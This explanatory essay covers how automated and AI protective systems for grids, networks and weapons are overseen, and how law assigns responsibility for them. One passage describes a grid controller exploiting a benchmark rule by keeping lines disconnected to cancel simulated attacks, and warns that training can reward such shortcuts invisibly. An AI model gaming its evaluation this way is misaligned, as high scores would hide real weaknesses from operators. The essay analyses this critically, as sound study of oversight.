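*Learning to Run a Power Network* is a series of competitions in which software operates a simulated grid. *A Rollout-Based Approach to Real-Time Topology and Dispatch Control* (Krame Kadurha, van der Burg and colleagues, 2026) describes an entry in the 2026 competition. The controller had to keep a grid with 186 lines and 62 generators running for a week, in five-minute steps. It could switch lines, rearrange connections inside substations, change generator output, and charge or discharge storage.

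A simulated relay disconnected any line that stayed overloaded for more than three steps, or immediately if its current passed twice the limit. The benchmark also included an opponent that disconnected lines without warning. It was due to attack in each of three regions about every 32 hours, with attacks lasting two hours on average.

At each step when the grid was under strain, the controller drew up possible actions, simulated their effects over the next ten minutes and compared the results. The team ran it on 764 scenarios alongside three simpler programs.

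| Program | Weeks completed, out of 764 |
|---|---|
| Full controller | 706 |
| Do nothing | 152 |
| Only reconnect lines | 92 |
| Existing optimisation program alone | 70 |

In the competition's final test, the controller completed 189 of 208 simulated weeks and failed in the other 19, or about 9%. That is far better than doing nothing. Real grids presumably lose lines less often, so this failure rate doesn't apply directly to them. Of the 58 failures in the local runs, 51 occurred when the simulator could not complete its calculation, for example because no workable power flow existed. In the other seven, the generators could not make the required changes.

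Training contributed almost nothing to this result. Krame Kadurha and colleagues tried trained components at three points in earlier versions and detected no benefit. A model that chose actions directly performed worse after training than before. They caution that this applies only to the models they tested, but Zetto and colleagues also conclude that reinforcement learning alone (trial-and-error learning from rewards) is not enough. The 2026 result is therefore better evidence for optimisation and simulation than for trained control.

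The controller also exploited a rule of the benchmark. The opponent cancelled an attack on a region if any line it could target there was already disconnected, so the team had the controller keep one such line disconnected in each region. Across the 764 runs, this cut attacks from 2,378 to 62. It prevented failure in 60 weeks but caused it in 33 others. The same rule partly explains why reconnecting lines did worse than doing nothing, since each reconnection could expose a region to attack again.

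On a real grid, the open lines would reduce spare capacity, and a storm or an attacker could take out a different line. Krame Kadurha and colleagues chose the tactic deliberately and explain its weakness. But training can reward the same kind of shortcut without anyone choosing it, and a high score would then hide the problem.

An error also affected the entry. On the competition's computers, the controller used the grid's initial layout to estimate how power would shift, even after it had changed that layout. It still performed well, probably because it checked proposed actions in a fuller simulation. A controller can therefore use outdated information about the grid without any obvious sign of trouble.

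The experiment covers only part of what protection requires. The 84-second Iberian collapse would fit inside one of its five-minute steps, and the benchmark concentrates on overloaded lines rather than high voltage. The controller also could not disconnect customers, so the results don't show which ones it would choose.

### Could a person step in?

The 2026 experiment did not test human intervention. The controller made 99% of its decisions in under 0.77 seconds, and the slowest took 10.2 seconds, so an operator could have had more than four minutes per step to review the proposed action. That might be too short, because one action could combine switching in several regions with changes at many generators. *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control* (2026) treats the need for operators to audit recommendations as a separate problem from performance.

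An earlier competition tested whether software could warn a person in time. In *Learning to run a power network with trust* (Marot, Donnot and colleagues, 2021), each program could raise an alarm when it had low confidence in its own actions. An alarm counted only if it came more than 10 minutes but no more than an hour before a blackout, and the ideal was 35 minutes. The rules also capped alarms at about 1.5 a day over the long run, to represent an operator's limited attention.

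The two best programs each avoided a blackout in 16 of 24 simulated weeks. The winner gave a valid alarm 20 to 45 minutes before 5 of its 8 failures. For the other three, the alarm came about 10 minutes before the blackout, too late to count as valid. If an operator could have saved the grid after every valid alarm, failures would have fallen from eight to three. That is a best case, because no real operator took part and the program sometimes identified the wrong part of the grid in its alarms.

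The winner sent 0.63 alarms a day, or roughly 80 over the whole test, and most did not precede a blackout. That is manageable by control-room standards, but an operator who had investigated a dozen alarms without finding an emergency might take less care with the next.

Marot and colleagues also found that a more capable controller can be harder to supervise. A simple alarm rule succeeded in 14 of 24 month-long scenarios when attached to a program that did nothing, but in only 10 when attached to one that took corrective action. The second program fixed some overloads, so alarms about them needlessly used up the operator's attention. Its remaining failures had more complex causes that the rule missed. A better rule raised the figures to 21 and 13.

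They concluded that the programs were not yet trustworthy enough. Newer programs may warn people better, but the 2026 results measure only how well the grid ran.

### Do faster attacks require automatic defence?

Thapa and colleagues argue that AI can speed up an attacker's search for weaknesses, help adapt the attack to each target and coordinate its stages. Defenders then have less time to respond, and a person may be too slow. As a simple model, suppose an intruder starts with one computer and doubles the number under control every τ minutes. If the defence takes T minutes to respond, the intruder by then controls

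2^(T/τ)

computers. With τ = 10 and 30 minutes to get approval, that is 8 computers. If AI shortens τ to 3, it is 1,024. A defence that responds within a minute would face only one or two in either case.

These numbers are invented, and a real attack would slow down as it ran out of vulnerable computers. The review by Thapa and colleagues sorts risks by mechanism and does not measure how much time AI saves attackers. Still, the model shows why a fixed approval time allows more harm as attacks spread faster.

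The argument is weaker for attacks that need long preparation. According to Cary and Cebul, attackers have spent up to seven months inside an industrial network before striking, because they had to learn how the plant worked. AI might shorten that period, but even a few weeks would give staff time to search for the intruder and decide what to do.

An automatic defence also has to be judged by the legitimate users it disconnects. If a hospital has 2,000 computers and its defence wrongly isolates each healthy one on 1 day in 10,000, there will be 73 wrong isolations a year. If each lasts two hours, the hospital loses 146 computer-hours, which is probably worth accepting to stop an attack that would shut down the whole network. But if one of the 73 computers is the server that holds medication records, isolating it could do more harm than all the other isolations combined.

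A trial that measures only the share of attacks stopped would miss this harm. Trials should also simulate staff doing their normal work, and record who loses service, for how long, and what they were doing at the time. CISA similarly tells operators to find out how many false positives to expect and how that number compares with the number of real events.

### Provoking the defence

An attacker may be able to cause an outage by triggering the defence. Cary and Cebul suggest that false pressure readings from a pipeline could lead the controller to raise the pressure to a dangerous level or could trigger a safety mechanism. In 2017, an error in malware at an oil and gas plant in Saudi Arabia put the plant's safety system into its fail-safe state, which shut the plant down. The attackers apparently did not intend the shutdown, and it may have prevented physical damage, but it shows that an intruder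 can stop a plant through its safety system even without AI.

A trained model might be harder to trigger with a single false reading, because it can compare many measurements. But an attacker who obtains a copy could try millions of inputs until one triggers it. If many utilities use the same model, that input might work on all of them, which would be a common-cause failure.

Provocation also undermines the earlier rule for when to act, p > C/M, because the attacker can change p, the chance that an alarm is real. Suppose a water company gets 100 alarms a year, of which 10 are real, and an unopposed attack does 20 times as much harm as an isolation. Since p is 10% and C/M is 5%, the company is right to isolate on every alarm. If an attacker sets off 900 more false alarms, p falls to 1%, which is below C/M, so isolating on every alarm becomes wrong.

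The company could raise its threshold or ignore more alarms, but the attacker may want that. Cary and Cebul warn that false alarms can desensitise operators before a real attack. The attacker can therefore benefit if the company acts on false alarms and causes an outage, or if it ignores alarms and leaves the network open.

This is a serious objection to letting a defence disconnect anything it flags as suspicious. It is weaker against milder automatic steps, such as blocking new remote connections to a limited number of pumping stations while the pumps keep running. The company could tolerate that response even if an attacker triggered it every day. Some protection can also stay off the network. Cary and Cebul mention mechanical pressure-relief valves, which limit the damage in a pipeline and are beyond the reach of any cyberattack.

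### Four modes of oversight

Sharma and Pursiainen propose four modes for dividing decisions between people and AI. Three match the familiar positions of people out of, on and in the loop. In the fourth, "human in command", people set the system's goals, safety limits and rules for escalation. The table lists these modes beside the closest advice from the nine agencies.

| Mode | Where Sharma and Pursiainen would use it | Closest advice from CISA |
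|---|---|---|
| Human out of the loop | Routine operation, and stabilising a grid within milliseconds | Limit active AI control without a human in the loop |
| Human on the loop | Predictive maintenance and steady operation | Monitor inputs and outputs, and set thresholds for returning to non-AI systems |
| Human in the loop | Restoring service and other high-consequence decisions | Involve operators and engineers, especially in critical actions |
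| Human in command | Crises and disaster recovery | Assign responsibility in advance, with senior leaders involved |

Sharma and Pursiainen differ most from CISA on actions that must happen too fast for a person to approve. Sharma and Pursiainen accept full automation of these actions if the design and its safeguards ensure safety. CISA does not forbid it, but warns that when AI directly influences control, problems can escalate before operators notice. Since nobody can approve an action within milliseconds, following CISA's advice closely would mostly mean leaving such actions to conventional relays.

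That seems the better default for now. The need for speed justifies automating an action but not using AI for it, because a relay is already fast enough. Sharma and Pursiainen also argue that AI struggles with cascades unlike anything in its training, which is hard to reconcile with their suggestion of full automation to prevent cascading electrical failures. An AI model might still improve on a relay where the danger depends on many measurements at once, as in Spain. Designers could then let the model adjust equipment within fixed limits and keep ordinary relays to trip the equipment. Sharma and Pursiainen cite an international technical report that discusses using non-AI safety functions in this way around AI-controlled equipment.

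The two documents also use "human in the loop" differently. Sharma and Pursiainen use it to mean that the system cannot proceed without human approval. CISA uses it more loosely, and suggests using safety thresholds and alternative sensors to create points where a person can intervene. A utility could therefore claim to follow CISA's guidance with an arrangement that Sharma and Pursiainen would call "on the loop".

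Sharma and Pursiainen expect systems to switch between modes as conditions change. Such a system has to detect when conditions become unusual, and a model may fail to do so in conditions its training data didn't cover. A simpler trigger, such as a disagreement between two independent sensors, might be more reliable, but it would also have to act early enough for the operator to take over.

Neither document tests its advice. Sharma and Pursiainen offer a conceptual framework. The agencies' guidance is voluntary, and security companies such as Darktrace and Palo Alto Networks contributed to it. But it recommends that owners consider whether established technology meets their needs before turning to AI, which is not obviously in those companies' interest.

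Both documents rely on people being able to take over. CISA wants every process that uses AI to be able to return to conventional automation or manual operation, but warns that heavy reliance on AI can erode the skills needed for manual operation. A water company could test those skills by switching off the AI for a shift at a quiet time of year and having staff run the pumps.

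## Who is responsible, and what does the law require?

Metro Vancouver, which owns Cleveland Dam, dismissed three employees less than a month after the dam's gate released the water that killed a father and son, according to Global News' *Metro Vancouver fires 3 people following deadly North Vancouver dam error* (2020). It had blamed a programming error, and its commissioner had accepted responsibility on its behalf. The dismissals did not address earlier decisions, such as the choice almost two decades before to do without a public alarm. A reliability analysis of the dam began only in 2022 or 2023, according to *Cleveland Dam (British Columbia, 2020)*.

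### Penalties after the phone outages

The FCC investigated AT&T's February 2024 outage and referred the case to its Enforcement Bureau, a step that could lead to a fine, according to Claims Journal's *AT&T February Wireless Outage Blocked More Than 92M Calls, Agency Says* (2024). A month later AT&T agreed to pay $950,000, but the FCC's order, *In the Matter of AT&T Enterprises, LLC* (2024), concerns an earlier outage, on August 22, 2023. In that outage, a contractor's technician disabled part of the network during testing, and the network failed to adjust automatically. The work had not gone through the stricter technical review that planned maintenance receives, according to The Star's *AT&T to pay $950,000 to resolve investigation into 911 outage* (2024).

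RCR Wireless' *FCC settles network outage issues with AT&T, Altice* reports that the 2023 outage lasted 74 minutes and blocked more than 400 calls to 911. AT&T therefore paid at most about $2,400 per blocked call in the settlement. The February 2024 outage blocked roughly 60 times as many 911 calls, but the FCC does not appear to have announced a penalty for it.

Australian law requires carriers to ensure that emergency calls reach the emergency service at all times, according to ACMA. In 2023 a preset safety limit in Optus's routers caused an outage in which 2,697 emergency calls failed. Optus's subsidiaries paid more than A$12 million in penalties, or about A$4,500 per failed call. The payment suggests that a carrier can be liable even when its protective equipment works as designed, although paying a penalty is not a court ruling.

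For the 2025 outage, ACMA can ask the court for up to A$250,000 for each of 1,005 alleged breaches, or about A$251 million in total, though the court could order much less. The maximum is nearly half of Optus's operating profit of A$550 million for the year to March 2026.

Less is known about penalties for individuals at Optus. Information Age reports that the chairman, John Arthur, promised consequences "from financial penalties through to termination in appropriate cases", but did not say for whom. A union official argued that senior managers should answer for the outage instead of junior staff. Two senior executives have since left, but the company's announcement did not link their departures to the outage, according to SBS's *Optus executives step down as triple-zero disaster fallout continues*. University of Sydney's *Even if heads roll at Optus, we may not know much* (2025) notes that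 the public may not learn what departing executives receive, because Optus is foreign-owned. In its annual results, Optus (2026) accepted "full accountability" and listed improvements, but did not mention individual penalties.

Telstra was more open after its own outage in July 2026. Its board cut the chief executive's pay by A$607,000, Shepparton News reports. Her total pay still rose by 11%, to A$6.8 million.

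### Does blaming individuals hide the cause?

Kerry Schott's review of the 2025 Optus outage attributed the engineers' mistakes to "a lack of care about a critical service" and a lack of discipline in following procedures. Surfing Complexity, which counts ten such mistakes in the review, objects that the review judges engineers without finding out how they normally worked. For example, the review lists the firewall's "low risk" classification as a mistake but does not explain why somebody chose it, and it could not determine why Nokia picked the 2022 procedure.

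The blog post overstates its case in claiming that none of the ten mistakes involved a failure to follow a process. Some engineers did not attend meetings to assess the planned work, and Arthur told senators that Optus had controls but staff had not followed them, according to TelSoc's *CommsDay Story of the Week* (2026). But the post is right about the engineer who carried out the upgrade. That engineer followed a procedure that colleagues had chosen and three reviewers had approved.

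Missed alerts are another example. Schott was astounded that staff attributed them to the planned work. But if every upgrade sets off an alert and only 1 in 100 has a real fault, an engineer who assumes the alert is a side effect will be right 99 times out of 100 and look careless the other time. The post quotes the safety researcher Richard Cook, who wrote that organisations are often ambiguous about how to balance production against risk, and that the people doing the work have to resolve this ambiguity. After an accident, others may call their choice an error.

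The distinction matters for prevention. Suppose an engineer makes a dangerous mistake in 1 of every 1,000 network changes. Replacing that engineer with an equally skilled one leaves the risk unchanged, while an independent check that catches nine in ten mistakes cuts it to 1 in 10,000. Three reviewers missed the omission at Optus, so a fourth might not have helped. Software that prevented anyone from locking a gateway while it still carried emergency calls probably would have helped.

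Schott blamed individuals, but the review also criticised Optus's relationship with Nokia as transactional. Schott later told senators that Optus's 40-page crisis document was too dense to follow easily and recommended a checklist (Crivellaro and Ikonomou, 2026, *Optus boss grilled over fatal outage as telco eyes cuts*). At the same hearing, the chief executive agreed that the company had a "culture of carelessness". That phrase covers management as well as engineers, but it does not explain why a careful person might have missed the fault. Among its more specific remedies, Optus now makes about 2,000 emergency test calls a day across small regions, which can reveal a fault regardless of who caused it.

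### The moral crumple zone

*Moral Crumple Zones*, by the anthropologist Elish (2019), describes how people may wrongly hold someone responsible for an automated system's action when that person had little control over it. The term comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. A moral crumple zone instead protects the technological system, in the words of EPIC, an organisation of ethnographers, "at the expense of the nearest human operator". Elish's cases include the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the crash of Air France Flight 447.

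The tactical director in the 2003 F-18 shootdown, whom an Army board wanted to reprimand, is a good example of the concept, because other people had chosen the crew's training and the batteries' unusual settings. The concept fits Cleveland Dam less well, because whoever programmed the gate had some control over what it did. Public accounts do not describe what each of the three dismissed employees did, so it is hard to judge whether they deserved the blame.

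The idea can also excuse too much. An operator who ignores a clear warning with ten minutes to act is partly responsible even if the system is badly designed. Institutions don't always escape punishment either, as the penalties against Optus show. But Optus can pay A$12 million and continue operating, while an engineer who loses a job over one mistake may struggle to find another. Fear of dismissal may also discourage staff from reporting the near misses that would reveal a weak procedure.

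### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, legally requires human oversight of some protective systems. The Act classes AI as high-risk when it serves as a safety component in running critical digital infrastructure or road traffic, or in supplying water, gas, heating or electricity. A safety component performs a safety function, or endangers people or property if it fails.

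Article 14 requires developers to design these systems so that they can be "effectively overseen by natural persons". The overseers must be able, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to understand the system's limits, stay alert to automation bias and override its output. They must also be able to stop the system so that it comes "to a halt in a safe state". Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

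These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU has postponed them to December 2, 2027.

Article 14 sets no minimum time for a person to respond, so a system that acts in 50 milliseconds could have a stop button that nobody can press in time. The Act allows developers to match the form of oversight to the system's risks, autonomy and setting, so limits chosen in advance might satisfy it. The Act also doesn't specify who the safe state must be safe for.

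Most of the protective systems that have caused well-documented harm would fall outside these duties even if every incident had happened in the EU. The Act's preamble excludes software that only carries out rules written by people, which describes most relays and probably the gate controller at Cleveland Dam. It also says that components used solely for cybersecurity are not safety components, so an AI program that isolates hospital computers during an attack might not qualify. The list of sectors covers water supply but does not mention flood barriers. The Act also exempts systems used only for military purposes.

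As a result, a fixed-rule relay and a trained model would fall under different rules even if they disconnected the same street.

### Failure rates instead of a supervisor

Engineers regulated the reliability of automatic protection long before the AI Act. IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, does not generally require a person to watch. Designers first decide how often an accident would be tolerable, then calculate how reliable the protection must be. For a system that rarely has to act,

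accidents per year = dangerous situations per year × chance that the protection fails when needed.

Suppose pressure in a tank becomes dangerous once every ten years, and the owner will tolerate an explosion once in 20,000 years. The protection may then fail at most once in every 2,000 times it is needed. The standard has four safety integrity levels, with limits ranging from fewer than 1 failure in 10 at level 1 to fewer than 1 in 10,000 at level 4. This tank would need level 3, which requires fewer than 1 in 1,000.

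In similar calculations, engineers commonly assume that an operator with adequate time still fails to respond correctly to an alarm about 1 time in 10. At that rate, a supervisor alone could not protect the tank. The approach can also greatly underestimate the failure rate, which comes partly from a model, if the designers overlooked a shared fault. It also depends on somebody having listed the right dangers.

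The main target in IEC 61508 concerns missed trips. The standard classes a fault that causes a false trip as a "safe failure", because it puts the equipment in its safe state. IEC 61511, a related standard for refineries and chemical plants, also requires designers to state the highest acceptable rate of false trips and to identify states that are safe individually but dangerous together. The Iberian blackout was an example of such a combination, since each power plant was safe when disconnected but having them all disconnected was dangerous for the country. However, IEC 61511 applies to a single industrial site, not to a national grid whose plants have different owners.

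### Rules for automatic weapons

The US Department of Defense's 2023 directive on autonomy in weapons requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it doesn't require a person to approve each shot. A weapon must complete an attack within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or ask for further instructions. Officials must test it under realistic conditions. Operators must be able to intervene even in the time-critical defences that are exempt from senior review.

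DiNapoli, a US Army lawyer, argues in *The End of the Loop* (2026) that the Department should stop judging systems by whether a human is in or on the loop. DiNapoli points out that these phrases set no minimum for what the person must contribute, and that which one applies depends on which tasks the loop includes. A driver using adaptive cruise control is in the loop if the loop includes steering, but only on it if the loop covers just speed and distance. DiNapoli would instead require meaningful human control over targeting, established at several stages of a system's development and use, and thinks US practice already comes close.

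There is still no treaty specifically on autonomous weapons. In November 2026, a UN review conference in Geneva gave government experts two years to develop an international instrument and recommend whether it should be binding, but no mandate to negotiate a binding treaty, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). The UN's disarmament chief called the outcome a "significant achievement", while the International Committee of the Red Cross considered it a missed opportunity.

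About 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. The convention's 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a proposal.

The Red Cross wants states to ban autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that directly target people, and to restrict the rest. Under that proposal, states could probably keep, within limits, air-defence batteries that fire automatically at missiles. The proposal would not prevent misclassifications like those of 2003.

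Existing law covers some of the danger. Armed forces must distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate harm to civilians and take feasible precautions, as Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026) notes. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions counts violence in defence as an attack, so these duties probably apply to an interceptor fired over houses. The United States has not ratified the protocol, but accepts the rule against disproportionate harm. If the duties do apply, a commander would have to consider the people below when setting the battery's limits, even if every missile works perfectly.

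### Who has to measure the harm from a correct action?

None of these rules clearly requires anyone to count the people hurt by a protective action that worked as designed. The AI Act comes closest in some respects. Article 9 requires developers to analyse foreseeable risks to health and safety, including when people use the system as intended. Article 73 requires them to report an "incident or malfunctioning" that leads to a death or serious harm, which might cover a correct disconnection. But critical infrastructure is exempt from the Act's duty to assess the effect on people's fundamental rights before using a high-risk system.

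Rules for power grids focus on errors. A North American standard, PRC-004, requires owners of protective relays on the main grid to investigate possible misoperations, including false and missed trips. If the relay operated correctly, the owner does not have to find out what happened to customers. Australian law focuses on whether emergency calls connect, not on what happens to the callers. The humanitarian rules cover the harm a commander expects an attack to cause, but impose no general duty to publish a count of the harm afterwards.

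California's new outage reports will not show how many customers became ill, but finding out need not be expensive. PG&E's 27,625 medical baseline interruptions in the first eight months of 2022 averaged about 114 a day. Calling every affected household for five minutes would take nine and a half hours of staff time a day. The most seriously hurt might not answer, so the utility would also need to compare its list with ambulance and hospital records. Privacy law could make that comparison harder than making the calls.
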